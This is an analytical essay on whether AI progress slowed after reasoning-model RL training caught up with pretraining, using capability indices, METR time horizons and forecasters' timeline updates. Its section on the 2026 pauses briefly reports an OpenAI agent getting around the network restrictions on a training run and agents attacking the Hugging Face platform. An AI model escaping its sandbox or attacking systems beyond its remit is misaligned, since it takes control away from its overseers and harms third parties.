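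*Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers an explanation for the levelling-off, based on a simplified model of a common RL method. But other researchers describe their results with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two descriptions in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

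Over the first 200 steps, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Cheng and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that both curves approximate the same training process over a limited range. So a developer that reports steady gains per tenfold increase, as Meta did for its Muse Spark model in 2026, may be far from a ceiling or close to one.

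On this evidence, RL on one model and one set of problems resembles the earlier case in which returns ended. RL by a developer who keeps enlarging all of its inputs more closely resembles the cases in which returns continued, because larger models and longer answers raise the ceiling on performance. The rate of those continuing returns is unknown, because the public studies extend their curves by a factor of about two and the forecasts need factors of ten or more.

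### Problems a computer can grade

Scaling up RL requires more compute and a larger supply of varied problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI thought such problems could run short, which would limit RL much as the supply of good examples limited instruction tuning.

Epoch AI argues that RL works best where a program can judge solutions easily and where the pretraining text already contains most of the relevant knowledge. Mathematical proofs meet both conditions, and a proof assistant can check huge numbers of attempts in parallel. A robot arm, by contrast, may need several minutes for each attempt at loading a dishwasher. Video editing is purely digital, but judging a cut takes a skilled person, and little of that skill is written down. For tasks like these, a developer can reach parity in compute and still have given the model very little practice.

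Training on one kind of problem helps unevenly with others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its performance on every other task.

They also found that on many tests, especially in mathematics, the RL-trained model was right more often on its first attempt but solved fewer problems than the original when both had 1,024 attempts. In those cases RL mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do, and that gain ends when the first attempt is as good as the best one. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. RL can therefore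 extend what a model solves in practice, though Cheng and colleagues show that making rare but valid strategies more common would be enough to do this.

If each type of task has its own ceiling and needs its own training problems, progress from RL will probably come as a series of bounded gains, as progress in post-training did after 2022. The pace would depend on how quickly developers can build new environments. Separate ceilings and problems would also weaken the case that RL's growth naturally ends when its compute matches pretraining's. One participant in the discussion of Ord's essay imagined a developer that would do best to give RL a 5% share of compute for skills that pretraining can also teach. That developer might still use 70% of its total compute on RL, because some valuable skills can only be learned by practice.

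## Has progress slowed as reasoning RL caught up?

The public record up to September 2026 shows no slowdown. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast and Ord's November 2025 estimate put parity between late 2025 and the middle of 2026. If they were roughly right, a slowdown should have been visible by September, unless something else was speeding progress up.

### Predictions for the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI frontier has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while non-reasoning models improved by only 6. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Suppose the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year until parity and then changed pace. By September 2026 it would have reached:

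| Outcome | Points per year after parity | Score if parity came in November 2025 | Score if parity came in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled-forward gain | under 6 | under 158.5 | under 162.5 |
| Level shift | 6 | 158.5 | 162.5 |
| Lasting rate change | 8 to 9 | 160 to 161 | 163 to 163.5 |
| No slowdown at all | 14 | 165 | 165 |

(The figures for a lasting rate change come from the toy model, in which progress after parity is a third to a half faster than before reasoning RL.)

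Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, a score of 167, higher than any prediction in the table. The prediction for a level shift with parity in November 2025 is 8.5 points too low, almost three times the width of Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for o1. If parity came in May 2026, the prediction is 4.5 points too low. A level shift that late is much harder to rule out, because the slower pace would have had only four months to show.

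The scores of a few well-known models show when the fast stretches came:

| From | To | Points gained | Months | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.0 | 14 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | o1 (December 2024) | 13.5 | 7 | 23 |
| o1 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7.7 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 17 | 13 | 16 |

Scores appear to have jumped when reasoning models arrived and then risen at a more moderate pace, which fits a one-time gain. But progress was no slower from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra than from o1 to GPT-5, even though most of the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra came after Ord's estimate. If each score could be off by 1.5 points either way, the rate was between about 8 and 15 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, and between 14 and 18 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The two rates may be equal, but the second is well above the old rate of 6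 points a year.

### Eight curves and no room for a slowdown

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated on four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The other two were indices it built itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared eight descriptions of the trend:

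- a single straight line
- one line for reasoning models and another for the rest
- a line with at most one bend
- five curves that get steeper over time, from one that barely accelerates to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, which for the ECI meant results up to June 2024, and measured its error on the results of the following months. Epoch AI then added one more observation and repeated the test. It also dropped single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, to check whether a different curve would rank first.

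Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best on every measure except WeirdML, where a single straight line fit best. The separate lines had a jump and a two to three times steeper slope for reasoning models. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that RL training has not concentrated on such conditions.

This is good evidence of an acceleration, but it cannot show whether the acceleration lasted, because none of the eight descriptions allows progress to speed up and later slow down. The five curves can only steepen or stay straight, the bent line has one bend, and the reasoning models have a single slope for the whole period. Epoch AI also had little data from after the catch-up. If parity came in November 2025, 14 of the 19 months between o1-preview and the study were in the catch-up phase.

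A slowdown in late 2025 would have changed the fit only slightly. For example, if reasoning models had improved by 15 points a year until November 2025 and then returned to the old rate of 6, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced results up to April 2026 would still rise by about 13.5 points a year, more than twice the old rate.

The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the break in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. In an informal reanalysis of METR's data, repeated thousands of times with a fifth of the models left out, half of the estimated breaks fell between late February and early May of that year. Reasoning RL could still be the cause, because a fit that allows a bend but no jump puts the bend where the old and new trend lines cross, which is earlier than the jump. For example, if capability jumped by 3.3 points in September 2024 and then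 grew by 8 points a year more than before, the lines would cross in April. Reasoning models would therefore produce an early break in this kind of fit, but another cause, such as RL on programming tasks before o1, is also possible.

### Time horizons and the bump at o3

METR (2026) published a revised table of time horizons in January. The 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

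The choice of tasks affects these numbers. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. With the new set of 228, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 became steeper although the models hadn't changed. METR considers the new set better and thinks it measures a slightly different trend.

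In August 2025, before this revision, Greenblatt argued that the faster trend might already be over. He calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. In his view, the data fitted a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by progress closer to the historical average. He expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years.

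The January table makes it possible to check this model by model. The last row uses METR's later figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version (3.6 minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (60 minutes) | 117 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3, April 2025 (121 minutes) | 50 days |
| o3 | GPT-5, August 2025 (214 minutes) | 137 days |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (320 minutes) | 188 days |
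| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (about 12 hours) | about 60 days |

The table supports Greenblatt up to November 2025. Progress was very fast up to o3 and then slowed, until the last doubling time was close to the earlier seven months. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the one-time gain from reasoning was over.

METR's estimates for two Anthropic models then contradicted that conclusion. If time horizons had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's level, they would have reached about 7.5 hours by February 2026 and a little over 9 by the end of March. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March. The best new models therefore beat Greenblatt's pace, though not every new model did. METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at about 6.5 hours in February. By then, Greenblatt had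 concluded that progress was faster than he had expected.

Some readers of METR's charts see the bump more clearly at the 80% success rate. The time horizon at that rate was about half a minute for both GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus a year later. It then rose quickly until o3 and seemed to return to its earlier slope at a higher level, as it would after a level shift. METR's figures were 55 minutes for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 two months later. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the slower slope did not last at this success rate either.

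The time-horizon scale may explain part of the bump. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

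GPT-4 was at the bottom of that easy stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it. About three of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 lie within the stretch. A model that improved at a constant rate would have gone through those three quickly and then appeared to slow down. So Fithian's result weakens both the case for a large acceleration in 2024 and the case for a slowdown in 2025. It doesn't explain the jump from 5 hours to 12, which is in the part of the scale where each doubling takes a normal amount of improvement.

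### Where METR's series stops being readable

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At the pace in the January table, 20% is about a month of progress, so the correction hardly affects the comparison between an 89-day and a 196-day doubling time.

A shortage of long tasks is the larger problem. The January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed human experts on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Planned Obsolescence gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Measured from o3, the lower end implies a doubling time of 212 days and the upper end implies 59 days, so the interval is consistent with both the old trend and the fast one.

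In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. At that point it had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The tracker therefore became uninformative in the months when a slowdown after parity should have appeared.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on work relevant to AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that required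 judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### A faster year at Anthropic

The strongest evidence against a slowdown comes from one company, Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Their main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

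METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, which is mostly the catch-up phase. So Anthropic's models later improved about twice as fast as they did when reasoning RL was growing quickest. Under all three outcomes, progress should have slowed if parity arrived in that period.

METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to Anthropic's own use of AI in research, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are hard to interpret, and a twelvefold gain would be hard to reconcile with models improving only twice as fast.

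There are reasons for caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports complaints that too much was missing and doubts about whether METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs.

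The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, so only a few months of data can distinguish a lasting acceleration from another jump.

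Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, which a company can do without advancing the frontier. This would explain why the public ECI shows no doubling. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's if the money went into data, staff and experiments, since METR excluded only training compute.

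The size of AI's contribution matters more to the question of parity than its exact cause does. If the end of the catch-up had cut frontier progress from 14 points a year to 8, anything that made research 1.75 times as productive would have hidden the drop. METR's estimate for Anthropic is in that range. The steady rise in ECI is therefore compatible with a one-time gain from reasoning RL plus a new, unrelated source of progress.

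### Success on real research tasks

Naam mainly argues that benchmarks exaggerate the level and growth of AI capability. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, he estimates that their models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

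OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the same work. From March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

The two accounts can be reconciled with a rough calculation. METR's curves assume that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Drawing such a line through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives:

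| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents got much better at long tasks but only slightly more reliable at short ones. Progress was fast at one success rate and nearly flat at the other, in the same company over the same seven months. (The 80% figures extend the line far below the shortest tasks used to draw it, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.)

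At the 50% level, the pace lies between METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months and its recent doubling time of three months. That would be consistent with a lasting change in the rate of progress after parity. But nobody has comparable figures from before reasoning models, when progress may also have been slower on real research tasks than on benchmarks. The kind of work changed as well. The time that OpenAI's staff devoted to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, with the fastest growth after July, when the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Success ranged from 25% on code for running models to 79% on monitoring training runs, so the average can change because researchers ask for different work, even if the models stay the same.

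### What else was changing

The most important missing number is the share of compute that leading developers give to RL. The public estimates end with xAI's July 2025 bar chart for Grok 4, so none covers the closed models of 2026. According to a description quoted by thezvi, METR saw Anthropic's figures on pretraining, RL and the compute used for each, but these are not public. Without knowing when RL compute matched pretraining compute, an observer can't tell whether the fast progress of 2026 came after the catch-up or was the last part of it.

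Developers also enlarged their pretraining runs. Greenblatt had expected this to speed up progress in 2026, and Todd suspected that Claude Mythos Preview resulted from an unusually large increase in compute. A bigger pretrained model improves scores by itself and, if the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues generalize, makes RL on top of it more effective. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in late November how its models' pretraining perplexity had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and reasoning RL does not affect it during pretraining. Similar data from several companies would help separate the contribution of pretraining from that of RL.

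Longer reasoning at inference also raises the scores. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, so a model that benefits from thinking longer gets a longer time horizon, with no adjustment for the extra tokens. Epoch AI's split between reasoning and other models can't separate the effect of RL either, because developers began to use more RL, more compute per answer and written reasoning within a few months of one another.

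All of this evidence comes mainly from tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and METR found in other work that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole. Gains from RL should appear first and fade first on tasks that a computer can grade, so these tasks are a sensible place to look for the end of the catch-up, but they are a poor guide to whether progress elsewhere ever accelerated.

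### The pauses of 2026

Two leading developers paused some of their RL training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused RL training of its latest models for deployment for two weeks. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around the network restrictions on a training run, and the company then paused training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October.

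The August pauses cannot have affected the comparison with GPT-6 Astra much. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on the ECI. The September pause came after that model's release, so it could only have affected later results. By late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Even if it had made no progress in the two months between the pause and those releases, the loss would be about 2.3 points, less than the usual uncertainty in one model's score. A cancelled release is more visible because the public frontier stays flat until the next model comes out, whatever the company has achieved internally.

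A pause in RL could still be mistaken for the end of the catch-up, because either one slows progress in mathematics and programming first. After a pause, though, progress should return to its earlier pace once training resumes, or briefly exceed it as delayed models come out, whereas a slowdown caused by parity should persist. Weak results from the autumn of 2026 would therefore be poor evidence of parity until several months of uninterrupted training had followed.

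## How much do the precedents change AI forecasts?

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach one working month, or about 167 hours, which would take log₂(167/12) = 3.8 more doublings. That means about 15 months if horizons keep doubling every 4 months, roughly the recent pace, or about 27 months if they return to the older pace of doubling every 7 months. Whether the fast pace lasts therefore changes the forecast for this target by about a year.

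### Dates for a month's work and a year's work

The gap between the two forecasts widens with every further doubling. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is 7.4 doublings away, and the same two rates give dates 22 months apart:

| Outcome | Doubling time after February 2026 | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting rate change, at the full recent pace | 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
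| Lasting rate change, at a lower pace | 170 days | November 2027 | July 2029 |
| Level shift | 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| Pulled-forward gain | slower, until horizons meet the old trend line | July 2030 | August 2032 |

The second row uses the 170-day doubling time that Greenblatt assumed in August 2025. In the last row, horizons return to an old trend line, which starts from the 3.6 minutes that METR measured for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and doubles every 7 months. That line reaches only 52 minutes by February 2026, so Claude Opus 4.6 was about 26 months ahead of it. The lead would disappear by July 2030 if horizons doubled every 14 months on average.

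Even if progress returns to the old rate, keeping the lead therefore brings month-long horizons 26 months earlier than the old trend would have. That is more than twice the 11 months gained from keeping the fast pace.

These dates are less precise than they look, because the current time horizon is itself uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a 7-month doubling time, that uncertainty alone means models could reach a month-long horizon (167 hours) anywhere from November 2026 to December 2028. This range is wider than the gap between the fast and slow forecasts. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody could currently confirm that a model had reached 167 hours.

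The choice of tasks matters even more. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that horizons on programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas seemed to be around 20 times longer than METR's. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 30 months at the slower pace. He tentatively believed that public models' horizons on these tasks had passed one month by March. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, horizons seemed to be a half to a third as long as METR's.

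METR's measure of human effort has a similar problem. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that METR times people who are new to the code, and that someone who works with it every day might need as little as a tenth of the time. He also cites a METR rule of thumb that, of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always succeeds at a third, sometimes at another third and never at the rest. An employer who needs reliable work has to wait longer, because horizons are shorter at higher success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes, so an 80% horizon of one working month would arrive in June 2028 at the fast pace and April 2030 at the slow one.

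### Why estimates of the lead differ

Published estimates of how far reasoning RL has moved the field ahead range from under a year to two years. The lower estimate is from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI data centres. In 2025 he thought RL was quickly catching up with pretraining, and that if the acceleration ended soon, it would be a one-time gain of less than a year.

A forecast from early 2026 gives the higher figure. It assumes that horizons doubled every 3.5 months through 2024 and 2025, that progress slows in 2026 as RL takes up a sizeable share of compute, and that it fully returns to the 7-month pace in 2027. Two years at the fast pace bring 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, so horizons end up about ten times longer than they would have been at the 7-month pace. Reaching the same length at that pace would have taken two more years. The forecaster added that developers had gained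 these two years without increasing compute any faster than before, which suggests that progress depends less on compute than many people had thought.

Both estimates follow from the same arithmetic. If the old trend doubles every D months and a fast phase with a doubling time of d lasts F months, the lead is

F × (D/d − 1)

The lead grows by three-quarters of a month for each month at a 4-month doubling time, and by a full month for each month at a 3.5-month doubling time. If the lead is less than a year, a fast phase with a 4-month doubling time lasted less than 16 months.

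An observer can also measure the lead directly. If a model's horizon is H, and an earlier model had a horizon of H₀ t months before, the lead in months is

D × log₂(H/H₀) − t

With D at 7 months, the result depends heavily on the models and tasks chosen:

| Starting point | End point | METR's tasks | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | older set | 4 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | newer set | 13 months |
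| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | newer set | 19 months |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | newer set | 26 months |

Nesov's estimate of a push of under a year fitted the data he had, when METR still used the older tasks and GPT-5 was new. METR's change of tasks then added nine months to the lead, although the models hadn't changed. Starting from the later version of GPT-4 adds another seven months, because METR found almost no improvement between the two versions. The old trend is uncertain too. If we use METR's revised long-run figure of 196 days instead of 7 months, the last lead in the table falls from 26 months to 22.

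### Forecasters who expected a slowdown

Based on his 170-day assumption, Greenblatt expected a horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028. He also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He expected slower progress in 2026 because part of the progress in 2025 had come from easy gains in RL and from spending more to run models on each task.

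Claude Opus 4.6 put progress ahead of Greenblatt's forecast even without a change in the doubling time. Its time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, and doubling every 170 days from there gives a horizon of two working weeks in May 2027, seven or eight months earlier than he had expected. METR's switch to new tasks accounts for about half of the difference. Greenblatt raised his probability again in April 2026, to just under 30%. He still thought the argument about easy gains held to a moderate extent, but he thought other developments mattered more.

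The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made a similar change. The group, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It had earlier estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months, longer than the recent data suggested, partly because the acceleration might have been temporary. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and his colleague Eli Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

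Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's faster doubling time cuts any remaining wait by 27%. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one year, which removes 1.6 doublings and accounts for about six months of the shift at his new pace.

Ord put the slowdown later. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and an appreciable one from 2027. He thought companies could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and then tenfold again, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times more compute. He also expected higher spending on inference to keep raising METR's time horizons, because METR's measure largely ignores cost.

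If RL was still a factor of ten short of parity in February 2026, it would have reached parity around July at the pace in Epoch AI's forecast. Strong results up to September would then be almost no evidence for or against Ord's prediction, and the first real test would come in 2027.

Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, saw a different level shift. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Claude Mythos Preview represented roughly six months of progress in three months. Over the next two months, up to the release of its successor, progress seemed to return to the old rate. Like Todd, Wiblin suspected that an unusually large training run had caused the jump, and he expected a similar one every year or two as companies obtained more chips. He warned that two data points weren't enough to be sure. METR's later study of Anthropic is evidence against a simple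 return to the old rate.

### Two opposite errors

Extending the catch-up rate indefinitely is the easier mistake to see. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists the assumption that inputs will keep scaling at the same rate among 14 common mistakes. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon at the end of 2030 would be about 165 working years with a 4-month doubling time, but two working years with a 7-month doubling time. A forecaster who misjudges how long the fast phase lasts would be off by less than a year on when the horizon reaches a month, but by a factor of 80 on the horizon at the end of the decade.

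The opposite error is to subtract a bounded gain from a trend that already consisted of such gains. According to the argument from Redwood Research, the 7-month trend already includes advances like the Chinchilla correction and instruction tuning. So a forecaster who thinks the gain from reasoning RL is over has reason to move from 4 months back towards 7, but would need separate evidence to move from 7 to 10, such as evidence that researchers have run out of promising ideas.

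Expectations in 2025 show how easily people go from overestimating AI progress to underestimating it. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), reasoning models led many people to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. By late 2025, analysts had noticed that companies couldn't repeat the first large increases in RL and thinking time, and many expected slower progress. During that year, the median date for strong AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Disappointment with how reasoning skills carried over to everyday tasks also contributed to the shift in expectations.

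The same article describes its explanation as doubtful, because companies have always found something else to scale when returns to the last thing fell. It was out of date within weeks, and a February 2026 update reports that experts were moving their forecast dates earlier again. Without identifying a new input that companies had begun to scale, the article suggests that probably either many small improvements had added up or models had become useful enough for wide adoption without any acceleration in the technology.

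Limits on funding are a separate reason to expect a rate below the old trend. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training systems might grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Once companies can no longer increase their funding, growth falls to 1.4-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase takes 22 years. If growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute, their doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to about 26 months.

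That would make an early lead more valuable. At the 4-month pace, horizons would reach one working year in July 2028, before the slowdown. At the 7-month pace, they would still be 2.4 doublings short at the start of 2029 and wouldn't get there until 2034. The slowdown would therefore widen the gap between the two paces from 22 months to almost six years. A real slowdown would be more gradual, and better algorithms might make up for some of it. Nesov's 2025 forecast also combined a lead with a slowdown. He credited RL with a lead of up to a year but expected the next generation of data centres to come late, so the performance that the old trend predicted for 2030 would arrive between 2030 and 2032.

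### Weighting the outcomes

A forecaster can spread probability across the rows of the first table. For example, they might give a 25% chance to the full recent pace, 35% to a 170-day doubling time, 30% to a level shift and 10% to a pulled-forward gain. The average date for a month-long horizon would then be February 2028, and the median would be November 2027. For a year-long horizon, the average would be November 2029.

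These weights are illustrative, but the last one should be low because, among the precedents, only the surge in the largest training runs after 2015 behaved like a pulled-forward gain. Raising that weight to 20% and lowering the level shift's weight to match delays the average month-long date by less than three months and doesn't change the median.

The weighted forecast puts month-long horizons nine months later than extending the recent pace does, and year-long horizons 16 months later. These delays are modest for an argument that people often use to dismiss short timelines. They are also smaller than the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work with the same model but whose median dates for the automated coder were two years apart in April.

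### If AI speeds up AI research

None of these dates account for AI changing the pace of research. If AI made progress 1.75 times as fast, a 7-month doubling time would become 4 months, eliminating the difference between a level shift and continued fast growth. The early-2026 forecast of a return to 7 months includes this possibility. According to that forecast, if the fast pace instead lasted through 2027, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months, enough to roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies and accelerate progress further.

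In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to base part of its forecast on this effect. The simplest version of the method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values are a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The group also extrapolated from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The group acknowledges that its members may have chosen their values with their existing views in mind.

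The group also had to account for a possible one-time gain when estimating how fast uplift was growing. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the median uplift was 1.25 with one model, and seven months later the average was 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. This implies that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so the group treated it as if it had arrived later, when the trend predicted, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

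Nobody has measured the current uplift well. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. An earlier METR study of software developers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

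Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because they still need chips for their experiments. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research staff had grown from tens to thousands without a radical acceleration. One researcher told him that work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon, mostly because of shared code, yet the field as a whole had only kept up its pace. AI assistance could likewise be one more gain needed to keep progress on its existing trend. But if AI can eventually do all of the research, each improvement in AI also adds to the supply of researchers, which shared code doesn't do.
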